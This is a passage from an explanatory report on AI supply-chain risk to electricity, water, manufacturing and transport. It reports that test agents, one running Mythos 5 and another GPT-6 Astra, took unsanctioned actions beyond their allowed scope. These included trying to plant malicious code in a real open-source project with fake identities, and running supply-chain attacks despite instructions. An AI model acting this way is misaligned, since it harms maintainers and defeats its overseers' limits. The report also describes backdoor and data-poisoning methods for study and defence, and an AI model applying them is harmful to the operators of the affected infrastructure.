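In a laboratory experiment, Rahaman and colleagues combined a malicious library with poisoned data. The library was disguised as an add-on that speeds up training. It detected a faint mark on poisoned images and amplified their effect, so that a single poisoned image could plant a backdoor that worked over 97% of the time on three standard image datasets. Five malware scanners detected nothing, which is unsurprising because their public rules do not cover this kind of attack. The attacker must first get the victim to install the library,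 and anyone who can do that can usually steal passwords with much less effort. The method makes more sense for an attacker who wants to stay hidden for a long time.

### Altered wrappers and hosted models

A deployed language model relies on other files besides its weights (its parameters). A prompt template adds instructions to whatever the user types, a wrapper program sends the result to the model and formats the reply, and configuration files hold the settings. An attacker who edits these files can change what the user sees without altering the weights, so the hash of the weights will still match the published one.

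Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, split a hidden instruction between a wrapper and a configuration file, so that each looked harmless when inspected alone. They demonstrated the attack on fifteen language and image models, including some accessed over a network. The altered wrapper could change a reply only after the model had produced it, and the attack needed a secret key on the machine where it ran. That makes an insider or a dishonest contractor a more plausible attacker than a stranger. Even so, an operator that hashes its model files should also hash its wrappers, templates and configuration files, which takes little extra work.

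The supplier of a hosted model also holds all these files, so an operator who sees a strange reply cannot tell which of them changed, or whether anything did. Most of the public evidence about hosted models concerns accidental flaws. Smith and Ingram mention one in Microsoft 365's Copilot, an office assistant, that could have leaked data through the documents it consulted. Intruders have also broken into suppliers, including Hugging Face, which disclosed a breach in July 2026, but a breach does not by itself show that anyone altered a model.

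### AI agents as attackers

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well seven AI models could break into a simulated company network. The models ran as agents, working through many steps without supervision. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

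The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent kept up its campaign for 34 hours, although the project had no connection with the test. Faulty instructions had made the agent's task look impossible by permitted means, and AISI is unsure how far the agent treated the situation as fiction. Most of the 19 actions were part of this one agent's campaign, so they are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

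AISI then used simulations to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Another model simulated the outside world, so no action reached a real system, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Markovic's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never carried a supply chain attack through to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra occasionally did so even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to the local network. The safety filters were off again, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

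For an assessor, the main lesson is that agents make attacks cheaper to attempt. An attack is worth attempting when the chance of success, multiplied by what success is worth to the attacker, exceeds the cost of trying. Researching a maintainer, writing a plausible contribution and keeping up several false identities used to take a skilled person's time. An agent can do much of this for the price of running it. Neither test shows that attacks on real projects have become more likely to succeed, and the attempt on a real maintainer failed. But when attempts are cheap, an attacker can afford many with a low chance of success, and volunteers who review code will have to catch more of them.

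Agents save attackers less effort in data poisoning, because writing 250 documents was already easy and getting them into a particular dataset is still the hard part. Agents might help by persuading a dataset's curator to accept the documents, but neither test included this.

### How likely are backdoored weights?

Smith and Ingram lean toward the view that code compromise is the proven threat and backdoored weights are mostly hypothetical. They argue that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that academics study, provided the attacker has access to the system. Criminals generally want money or passwords, and malicious code gets them right away. A backdoor planted in a model helps the attacker only if an operator chooses that model, later training leaves the backdoor intact, and the trigger reaches the model at a useful moment.

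The opposing view is that backdoors rarely come to light because few people can detect them. Security staff know how to look for the things malicious code does on a computer, such as sending data out, but a backdoored model does nothing unusual until its trigger appears. Judging by the code that Nguyen, Le and Babar examined, most developers would not notice a swapped file either.

The lack of reported cases is not conclusive, because it depends partly on how likely someone is to find and report a backdoored model. If n such models are in use, and each has an independent chance d of someone finding and reporting it, the chance that the public hears of none is (1 − d)ⁿ. With 100 models and d at 5%, that chance is about 0.6%, so the lack of reports would be good evidence that there are fewer than 100. With d at 0.1%, the chance is about 90%, and the lack of reports would be almost no evidence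 of that. The disagreement is largely about d, which nobody has measured for models in ordinary use.

The first view seems right about criminals. It fits years of malicious packages and model files, and a thief has little use for a backdoor that may never be triggered. It is weaker for a government preparing for a conflict, which might value a hidden fault in an adversary's targeting or grid software because nobody would see it until it was needed. One objection to the second view is that a backdoor that someone has used should have caused at least one strange and harmful error, and after years of widespread sharing one might expect a confirmed case. But operators may well attribute such errors to the model's ordinary mistakes, which would weaken this objection.

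### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from a blind trial. Organisers would plant backdoors in some models in a large set and ask several teams to find them, without telling the teams which models were clean. The share they found would be an estimate of d. The same teams could then examine the models that people download most. If they found most of the planted backdoors and none in the popular models, the threat from backdoored weights would look much more hypothetical. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of backdoor that the organisers thought to plant, and a capable government might use a different kind.

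Incident records could help at much lower cost. After a serious model error, the operator would keep the exact input, the model file, the wrapper and the settings. Investigators could then run the same input through a copy of the model whose origin they trust. If the error disappeared, they would compare the files to find what had changed. If it remained, they could not rule out a backdoor, because an attacker might have planted one before the trusted copy was made. For a hosted model, the supplier would have to keep these records, and few customer contracts are likely to require this.

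Dataset maintainers could look for poisoning by checking whether the images at the listed URLs still match their original hashes and who has bought expired domains. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone was using their expired-domain attack and found none, but that was several years ago. Repeating the check each year would show whether attackers had started using it.

The developers of the largest models could also repeat Hu and colleagues' experiment on their own training systems. The attack worked better on larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. But commercial models are far larger than those tested and often go through an extra stage of training on high-quality text, which the experiment left out. If that stage reliably removed backdoors, poisoning public text would be much less attractive to attackers, although an insider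 could still alter the finished weights.

An assessor can rate the likelihood of tampered libraries and malicious model files from the record of incidents, but "unknown" is the better rating for backdoored weights until such results exist. A rating of "low" would imply that people had looked for backdoors and found none, and could lead an operator to skip testing a model that opens circuit breakers or releases payments without human approval.

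## Rating exposure so that sectors can be compared

An assessor can rate exposure even when the likelihood of a compromise is unknown. A rough measure needs three quantities:

- d is the share of the function that depends on the outside component, from 0 to 1.
- a is the share of the component's outputs that people or machines act on without an independent check, also from 0 to 1.
- t is the number of days the operator needs to notice a compromise and replace the component, counting from the first bad output.

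Exposure is d × a × t, measured in days. An exposure of 3 is equivalent to running the whole function on the compromised component for three days with nobody checking it. The measure is an illustration, not an established standard. Nobody has tested it against real compromises, and the examples below use invented numbers.

The factors are multiplied because each can cancel the others. *Hidden Amplifiers* (Podder, Gonzalez Arellano and Ray, 2026) scores code in software packages by multiplying how complex and central it is by how many other projects depend on the package, because a sum would give some risk even to complex code that no other project uses. The paper also lists the drawback that a single zero makes the whole score zero. An assessor should therefore be slow to enter a zero for a, since few checks catch everything. If the check misses a share m of bad outputs, a better value is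 a + (1 − a) × m.

To estimate d, the operator can ask how much of the function would stop or change if it switched the component off. A supplier's good reputation cannot replace this estimate. *AgOSS* (2026), a study of open-source farming software, found little relationship between a project's Scorecard rating, which measures how carefully its maintainers run it, and the vulnerabilities it inherited from other packages. The system's logs are usually the best source for estimating a. Neither a clerk who approves every output within two seconds nor a second model built from the same base model counts as an independent check.

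### Two invented systems

The first system forecasts electricity demand. The company bases 80% of its power purchases on the forecast, and for 30% of forecasts nobody compares the figure with another source. The second system screens a bank's payments for fraud. An outside model does 60% of the screening and the bank's own rules do the rest. The bank's computers act automatically on 90% of the model's scores.

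| | d | a | t (days) | Exposure (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | 0.8 | 0.3 | 14 | 3.4 |
| Payment fraud screen | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Payment fraud screen, slower detection | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10 | 5.4 |

The forecaster has the higher exposure when t is five days for the bank's fraud screen, but that figure was a guess. If detection is slower and t is 10, the fraud screen's exposure doubles and the order reverses. The two systems tie when the fraud screen's t is about 6.2 days, so underestimating it by little more than a day would change the ranking.

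Such an error is easy to make. A fraud model that lets certain payments through raises no alarm at the bank, which may not learn of the fault until a customer spots a payment on a monthly statement. An assessor should also doubt the five-day figure because the bank checks few outputs, and the fewer it checks, the longer a fault is likely to last. The bank can measure t with a drill in which it plants altered scores on test accounts without warning the fraud team, times how long the team takes to notice, and then times the switch to a backup.

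### From exposure to risk

Turning exposure into risk takes two more numbers. Let p be the probability of a compromise in a year, and h the harm from one day of running the whole function on bad, unchecked output. Then

risk = p × h × (d × a × t),

which is the expected harm per year. Suppose h is $200,000 for the forecaster and $500,000 for the fraud screen. With the original values of t, a compromise would cost about $670,000 at the electricity company and $1.35 million at the bank. The fraud screen now ranks first, although its exposure is lower.

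The likelihood of compromise, p, is hard to estimate. If an assessor can say only that it lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the guess can change the result a hundredfold, while the two exposures differ by about a quarter, so the final figure would mostly reflect the guess. It is better to report exposure, harm and likelihood in separate columns and leave the last one blank where necessary, especially as official sector assessments have not managed to estimate it either. The first two columns are still useful. In this example, they show that the forecaster is the greater risk only if its component is more than twice as likely to be compromised. People can sometimes make that kind of comparison, for instance between an anonymous upload and a model from a supplier with strict controls, even when they can't estimate either likelihood.

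The formula also assumes that harm builds up evenly from day to day. That is reasonable for bad power purchases but wrong for a chlorine pump, which could do its damage in an hour. Where one bad output could kill someone, the assessor should ignore the day count and consider the worst harm a single output could cause.

### Criticism of scores and matrices

Many organisations rate risk with a matrix, a table that gives a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. When the frequent hazards are mild and the rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than chance.

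Risk matrices can rank a smaller loss above a larger one, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) shows with an example from Cox's work. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks count as frequent, and the second gets the higher rating because each spill is bigger, even though the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week.

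Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The severe infections were indeed the rare ones, and the "low" band contained risks that differed a thousandfold. However, the matrix did not rank any pair of the twelve infections in the wrong order. Wrong rankings appeared only after the researchers added points from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions. Twelve infections are too few to defend matrices in general, but the advice is sound.

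Krisper's main objection is to multiplying ranks. If "high" is 3 and "moderate" is 2, their product is 6, but that number has no clear meaning because ranks show only order. The car industry long used such a score, multiplying ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, points out that a life-threatening fault that is easy to detect (10 × 6 × 2) scores 120, the same as a barely noticeable fault that nobody would detect (2 × 6 × 10). In 2019 the industry's handbook introduced a priority table that gives severity the most weight.

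The exposure measure avoids the problem with ranks because shares and days are real quantities, so ten days is twice five. However, components with different weaknesses can still have the same exposure. A component that controls everything unchecked for one day has an exposure of 1, and so does one with d and a both at 0.1 that goes unnoticed for 100 days. The first needs a check on its outputs and the second needs better monitoring, so an assessor should publish the three values beside the product.

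Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, adds that product formulas ignore correlations between their parts. This is harmless when all three values are measured on one system, but it can distort sector averages. Suppose two banks depend entirely on outside models. One has a = 0.9 and t = 10, for an exposure of 9, and the other has a = 0.1 and t = 2, for an exposure of 0.2. Their average exposure is 4.6. Averaging a and t first and then multiplying gives 3, which is too low because the bank that checks least is also the slowest to notice a problem. The assessor should therefore calculate each operator's exposure before averaging.

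False precision is the hardest of these objections to answer. The chipmaker NVIDIA scores hazards in its AI products from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that it is unclear how the company arrives at the component scores. The sample entry in NVIDIA's document gives a hazard a score of 49, which the company's own scoring table cannot produce for any single hazard; the nearest possible score is 48. Simkin and colleagues say that relative levels matter more than exact ones, and the same is true of exposure. If d, a and t are estimates, 3.4 and 2.7 both mean "about three days", and the difference does not justify moving money from one system to the other.

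### Attackers who choose the weakest point

Unlike a natural hazard, an attacker might read a risk assessment and change plans in response. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the list avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they look unlikely to work. The attacker picks the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker saw it.

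Another of their examples applies even if the assessment stays secret. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target. B is more likely to succeed, so a simple analysis puts all the protection there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not. Protecting only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the protection saves 576,000.

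Ezell, who defends the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, replied that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know. In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot take account of information that terrorists have and analysts lack. That seems right for supply chains too, since an attacker who has already stolen a library maintainer's password has information that no analyst's estimate includes.

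An exposure rating does not include an estimate of what attackers will do, so most of this criticism does not apply to it. An operator could still misuse the ratings by spending the whole budget on the top-rated system and leaving the second unprotected. Averaging ratings across components is also a mistake, because an attacker who wants to compromise a function that relies on four outside components needs only one of them. The function's rating should be at least as high as that of its most exposed component.

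### Ranges, scenarios and worst plausible cases

An assessor who is unsure of a value can give a range. Suppose the forecaster's d is between 0.7 and 0.9, a between 0.2 and 0.4, and t between 10 and 20 days. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives an exposure between 1.4 and 7.2. For the fraud screen, with d between 0.5 and 0.7, a between 0.85 and 0.95, and t between 5 and 10 days, the exposure is between 2.1 and 6.7. These ranges overlap, so the assessor cannot tell from them which system is more exposed. The extremes are unlikely, since all three values would have to be at the same end of their ranges. Krisper therefore recommends having a computer draw thousands of values from each range and combine them to estimate how often each system has the higher exposure.

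Asking for ranges may also change the answers people give. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025) had health professionals rate the same scenarios both on an ordinary matrix and with intervals. The two methods gave systematically different results, particularly for probabilities, but that alone does not show which was more accurate.

When a range is too wide to be useful, AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, recommends using scenarios instead of numbers. In one possible scenario for the forecaster, someone takes over the university group's account on the model hub, the vendor downloads the altered base model, and the forecasts are too low on the coldest evenings of January. The assessor then asks the control room staff who would notice first and what they would do next. A scenario can reveal a missing backup that no score would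 show, but it covers only the events that someone thought of.

The third alternative is to rank systems by their worst plausible case. Britain's National Risk Register does something similar, rating the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case" version of each event (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021, *How People Understand Risk Matrices*). For the two invented systems, multiplying the top of each range by the daily harm gives about $1.4 million for the forecaster and $3.3 million for the fraud screen, so the fraud screen comes first whatever the ranges for exposure suggest. Brown and Cox apply the same idea to choosing defences when the attacker's probabilities are unknown. In their example, they would protect both targets lightly, which limits the worst outcome to 200,000 deaths instead of a million.

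Under this ranking, operators that have measured nothing will have the widest ranges and so tend to rank highest, even if they are well protected. This drawback is probably acceptable, because it gives them a reason to run the drill. The word "plausible" needs more care, since an assessor with a vivid imagination can push any system to the top. Each worst case should therefore come with a written account of how it could happen.

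### Four questions for every sector

An assessor will rarely find published figures for d, a or t. The same facts can be approached in words, which is also the aim of Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, who sort AI suppliers into categories so that people without technical training can "consider the right questions". Four questions apply to every sector:

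1. What does machine learning do there? The answer should name decisions, not products, and say how much of each function would stop without the component.
2. Who supplies it, including the companies behind the one on the invoice? The answer bears on likelihood.
3. What stands between its output and harm? It may be a person with the time and knowledge to disagree, a separate system, or a physical limit such as a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose.
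4. How soon would someone notice a fault? A drill or a past incident is good evidence. If the operator has neither, the assessor should write "unknown" and use the longest plausible delay.

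## Electricity, water, manufacturing and transport

A wrong output from a model in these sectors can open a circuit breaker, speed up a pump or stop a car from braking. The computers that monitor or control such equipment are called operational technology. Most machine learning used with operational technology only informs decisions made by people, by forecasting demand, predicting which machine will fail or looking for cracks in photographs. Some models control equipment directly.

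CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025, arranges uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment.

| Level | What is there | What machine learning does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Little directly; the sensors supply data for models elsewhere |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process | Small pretrained models spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
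| 2 | Control screens and software for one line or plant area | Models warn operators of early signs of a fault |
| 3 | Systems that supervise a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5 | Office networks | Language models and agents help with paperwork and analyse exported data |

Level 1 deserves the closest scrutiny because a pretrained model in a controller is an externally supplied component that can act without anyone watching. Advice from models at higher levels is not always safer, because staff who have followed a forecast for years may stop questioning it.

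### What electricity companies use

Almost every large electricity company uses some machine learning. In April 2026, the consultancy Deloitte surveyed one executive at each of 60 US investor-owned utilities, and all 60 utilities were testing or using conventional machine learning. Between 35% and 52% had deployed it to maintain infrastructure, depending on the task, and 32% to 37% had deployed it in planning and design. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand and 53% use it to predict maintenance and monitor equipment.

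Figures for newer kinds of AI are harder to trust. Only 38% of the utilities Deloitte surveyed were testing or using AI agents, yet S&P Global found that 27% of energy and utility companies had "fully integrated" them. In the S&P survey, more companies had fully integrated generative AI (35%) than pattern recognition (23%), which the industry has used for much longer. Some respondents may have counted an office chatbot available to all staff as full integration. Adoption rates also don't measure how much of a function would stop without the model, which is needed to rate exposure.

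Verdantix's *Market Insight* describes adoption of machine learning as growing in forecasting and planning but limited in real-time autonomous control. ERCOT, the grid operator that manages 90% of Texas's load, fits this pattern. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), it uses machine learning to forecast the charge left in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers, up to a week ahead. Using machine learning to speed up real-time power flow calculations was only a possibility.

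ERCOT also gives a rare indication of how long a fault can last. Some errors in its market prices could go unnoticed for more than six months, even though staff look for them. Most of the errors come from wrong input data, and ERCOT is building a machine learning tool to find them faster. Nobody was trying to hide these accidental errors, so an assessor has reason to be wary of a utility that expects to notice a deliberate error within days.

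Some utilities also let software control the flow of power. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart meter data to predict which transformers will fail and can reroute power automatically. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages. In fire-prone regions, a model can trigger the shutdown of a power line when it detects dangerous conditions nearby.

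Large utilities sometimes build their own models, while smaller ones usually buy a finished product or a service. Others get models built into equipment. The meter company Itron is adding NVIDIA processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that models can run at the meter. Dairyland Power Cooperative offers other rural cooperatives the generative AI system it built for itself. A compromise of either product could affect many utilities at once. Stewart and colleagues add that small utilities often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed. Many have still moved quickly to cloud services because they face less regulatory oversight.

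### Experiments on grid models

The public evidence of what a compromised grid model could do comes from simulations. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) studied optimal power flow, a calculation that grid operators often repeat every 15 minutes. It finds the cheapest combination of power station outputs that meets demand without exceeding the limits of any line or generator. A neural network trained on solved examples can approximate the answer much faster.

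The researchers trained three such networks on 200 examples from a simulated grid with 200 connection points, then altered the demand figures in the training data. They measured how far each answer was from the lowest possible cost and how far it fell outside the grid's physical limits.

| Network | How it handles limits | Cost error, clean | Cost error, poisoned | Distance outside limits, clean | Distance outside limits, poisoned |
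|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | Training penalises violations | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30 |
| DC3 | It corrects the answer afterwards | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33 |
| LOOP-LC | It can only give answers within the limits | 3.8% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary check of the limits would reject the poisoned outputs of the first two networks but accept every output of the third, even though its cost error had nearly tripled. The third design is still the best of the three because poisoning did far less damage to it, but the operator would have to check fuel costs to detect that damage.

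The attack's assumptions favoured the attacker, who knew the dataset and roughly how the network worked, and could change each demand figure by up to 75%. Agah and colleagues argue that such changes were hard to spot because most of the figures were very small. An engineer who compared the altered figures with last year's demand would probably have noticed.

Subtler attacks aim for an output that looks normal. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, planted backdoors in models that forecast the output of small generators, such as solar panels, on a local network. The trigger is a pattern in the recent readings. To choose the false forecast, the researchers searched past data for real periods that would cause the most trouble if the operator planned for them by mistake. They then adjusted the worst of these slightly to make them worse still:

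maximise J(Y + δ), with every entry of δ no larger than ε.

Here Y is the real past period, δ the adjustment, ε a small limit and J the cost of running the network. Further constraints keep the result physically possible. In the paper's tests, this attack distorted the forecast less than an earlier method did but caused a larger operating loss. A utility that monitors only the average forecast error could therefore miss the attacks that cause the largest losses.

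The attacker has to poison the training data and later get the trigger into the live readings. Few outsiders could do both, but a metering contractor like the one in the demand forecaster's component list could, because it supplies the past data and may also run the live feed.

In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) attacked a forecasting model by tampering with its weather data, without altering the model itself. The model predicts how much power each district will draw as a utility reconnects districts one at a time after a blackout. The attack finds the few weather values that most influence the forecast and changes only those. An attacker who cannot see inside the model can estimate a value's influence by querying the model with that value slightly raised, then slightly lowered, and comparing the forecasts.

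The false forecasts made some stages of the restoration plan impossible on a modified version of a standard test network with 123 connection points, because local generators could not match the real demand or change their output quickly enough. Chao and colleagues point out that weather data often comes from outside services without strong cryptographic protection. The attacker takes over the channel that delivers the data, so hashing the model file would not reveal the attack. Weather forecasts also increasingly come from AI models that many sectors share.

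Defences have had mixed results. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of the subject, describes an experiment in which poisoned demand or temperature data damaged forecasts even with detectors in place. A newer method did better in a test reported in *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026), in which an attacker had poisoned a tenth of the series in an electricity dataset. The method found 31 of the 32 poisoned series and raised three false alarms, and the triggered forecasts were about three times as far from the attacker's intended pattern. On highway traffic data with a twentieth of the series poisoned, it found all 18 poisoned series but also flagged 19 clean ones. Staff could check those 37 series by hand, so even the second result would be useful, at least against the kinds of backdoor tested.

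### What CIP-013 covers

CIP-013 is the mandatory supply chain standard for North America's bulk power system, which consists mainly of large power stations, high-voltage lines and their control centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes it, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it. According to the practitioner's commentary *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013*, FERC asked for such a standard in July 2016. Few utilities had reason to think about pretrained models at that time.

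The standard requires a company to plan how it will assess the risks of vendors' products before buying them. The plan must cover how vendors will report incidents and known vulnerabilities, and how the company will verify that software is genuine and unaltered. According to PubKGroup, a legal news service, the original supply chain standards cover hardware, software and services for industrial control systems. NERC's *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026) explains that the assessments concern vendors, products and services, while a separate standard deals with weaknesses in particular systems.

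The standard therefore covers a model inside a vendor's control software as part of the product, but it does not address the model's training data or which earlier model it came from. Verifying the software would also not detect a backdoor planted before its release. If an engineer downloads a free model from a model hub, there may be no vendor to assess.

NERC's standard *CIP-013-3* (2024) exempts companies that have no high-impact or medium-impact systems, along with nuclear plant systems covered by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cyber security rules. It also does not apply to most local distribution networks. NERC's definition of the computers it protects covers only those whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand probably does not meet that test, even though a bad forecast could leave too few power stations ready to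 run.

In September 2025, FERC gave NERC 18 months to submit stronger supply chain standards (FERC, 2025). The new standards must also cover other computers on the same protected networks, which could include a server that runs a model beside the control system. In May 2026, NERC was drafting the next version, CIP-013-4 (Johnson, 2026, *2025-06 Project Update*).

FERC encouraged companies to validate the data they receive from vendors but declined to require it. "Data" here probably means information about the vendor's products, not training data. An AI bill of materials is information of that kind, so a company could accept one unchecked and still comply. Regulators also seem to have ordinary software in mind. MRO, which oversees grid reliability in much of central North America, illustrates supply chain risk with a faulty CrowdStrike update, malicious code in the XZ Utils package and ransomware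 spread through the service provider Kaseya.

### Water and manufacturing

There seems to be no survey of water utilities comparable to Deloitte's, and no public record of where their machine learning models come from. The known uses are mostly advisory, such as forecasting demand and finding leaks, although some plants let machine learning software schedule pumps or control the air supply in wastewater treatment.

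Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. That figure covers most industries and includes office uses, so the share of factories where a model affects production is probably lower. Factories use machine learning to predict breakdowns, where its output is advisory, and to reject faulty parts by camera and guide robots, where it acts on the product directly.

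Low adoption reduces exposure by lowering d, but a small security staff increases it by raising a and t, because fewer people check the outputs and faults last longer.

Suppose a small waterworks lets a vendor's model make 20% of its pumping decisions, 80% of the model's outputs go unchecked, and staff would need 30 days to notice a compromise and replace the model. The exposure is 0.2 × 0.8 × 30, or 4.8 days. The invented electricity company had a lower exposure, 3.4 days, although it relied on its model for four times the share of its work. A routine software update that doubled the waterworks' reliance on the model would raise its exposure to 9.6 days without anyone deciding to buy AI.

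This combination may be common. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 3,300 people, and a town of that size rarely employs a security specialist. But small plants have some advantages. The person on duty may know how to run the plant by hand, and a small dosing pump can add only a limited amount of chemical. An assessor should count these advantages only after seeing someone switch to manual control and reading the pump's maximum rate.

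A compromised model in a factory may cause harm outside it. If an inspection model accepts cracked brake parts, the production line keeps running normally, and the defect may be discovered months later, on the road. The factory could cut up a random sample of accepted parts every day. This check does not depend on the model and would find a common defect quickly, but it could miss a rare one.

### Driving, rail and aviation

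Road vehicles are the clearest case of machine learning in direct control. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 15 million rides in 2025, usually with nobody at the wheel. Many ordinary cars also use trained models to keep in lane or brake in an emergency. In rail and aviation, machine learning mostly helps with inspection and planning. Cameras photograph track, wheels and engine parts, and models pick out images that may show damage. The flight controls of airliners still run on conventional code.

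Researchers who develop driving models share a few public datasets, including KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. The licences of all three restrict commercial use, so the largest developers rely mainly on recordings from their own vehicles. Smaller suppliers and inspection companies depend more on shared components, and often start from an image model that someone else trained. Errors in public data can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2020 Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow checked 15,000 images in a popular driving dataset from Udacity, an online school. He found missing or wrong labels in about a third of them, and some of the unlabelled objects were pedestrians. Deliberate changes to a few labels would have been less obvious than these omissions, so they would have had a good chance of going unnoticed.

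In *BadNets*, the best-known experiment on a driving component, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic sign detector to read stop signs with a small sticker as speed limit signs. It made that mistake on more than 90% of the stickered signs and performed normally on clean ones. They then retrained the model to recognise Swedish signs, as a foreign buyer might. The backdoor survived, and the trigger cut the new model's accuracy by about 25% on average.

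The detector processed one image at a time. A car that also had a detailed map showing the stop sign could slow down at that junction regardless of the detector's output. Using more frames would help less, because the sticker is visible in all of them.

Approval regimes differ in whether they would make a manufacturer look for such a problem.

| Regime | How approval works | Does it ask about training data? |
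|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles, United States | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards | No |
| Road vehicles, EU and others under UN Regulation 155 | Authorities audit how the manufacturer manages cyber security, including risks from suppliers | Not specifically |
| Rail, Europe | Independent assessors check safety software against standards built around written requirements | Little, if at all |
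| Aviation, Europe | The aviation safety agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning asks applicants to trace data from its origin through every processing step | Yes, in guidance |
| Aviation, United States | The Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 | No general rule yet |

Railway standards are hard to apply to trained models because they call for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and a trained model may have no such code. Track inspection has a stronger safeguard in the United States, where federal rules require qualified people to examine the track at set intervals. Railways have sought permission to do this less often where they use automated inspection, but each visit they drop would remove a check that does not depend on the technology.

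The EU's AI Act goes further than most of these regimes. It requires developers of high-risk systems to consider where their training data came from and to take measures against poisoned data and tampered pretrained models. Safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas and electricity count as high-risk. These duties do not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, because other EU laws govern their approval. The European Commission must take the duties into account when it writes new rules under those laws, so similar duties may eventually apply there too.

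### What the joint guidance asks of vendors

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners has four principles: understand AI, consider whether operational technology needs it, set up governance, and build in oversight and failsafes. Its advice on vendors is the most useful part for a supply chain assessment.

| What operators should seek from vendors | How it helps against a compromise |
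|---|---|
| Contracts that give explicit details of AI features | Reveals models that nobody bought as AI |
| A software bill of materials, and the origin and hosting of AI models | Shows who could have altered a model |
| Notice when the vendor finds that the AI can give bad advice or act wrongly | Shortens the time to detection |
| A clear policy on how the vendor uses operational data | Limits who can see or copy readings that would help an attacker |
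| The option to run on site or without constant internet access | Limits what someone who seizes the vendor's systems can do |
| Conditions for switching AI features off, under the operator's control | Shortens the time to replacement |

The last item may be the most valuable, and an operator can test it in an afternoon. The bill of materials is weaker than it looks because the guidance sets the same minimum elements for AI as for ordinary software, so an operator should ask separately for the model's lineage and training data.

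The guidance also recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network, and keeping a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and warns that an AI system that acts directly can cause a problem that grows before operators notice it.

One of its examples shows how easy it is to overlook sabotage. A fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures lists only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. An attacker would be more interested in making the model report that a failing generator is healthy.

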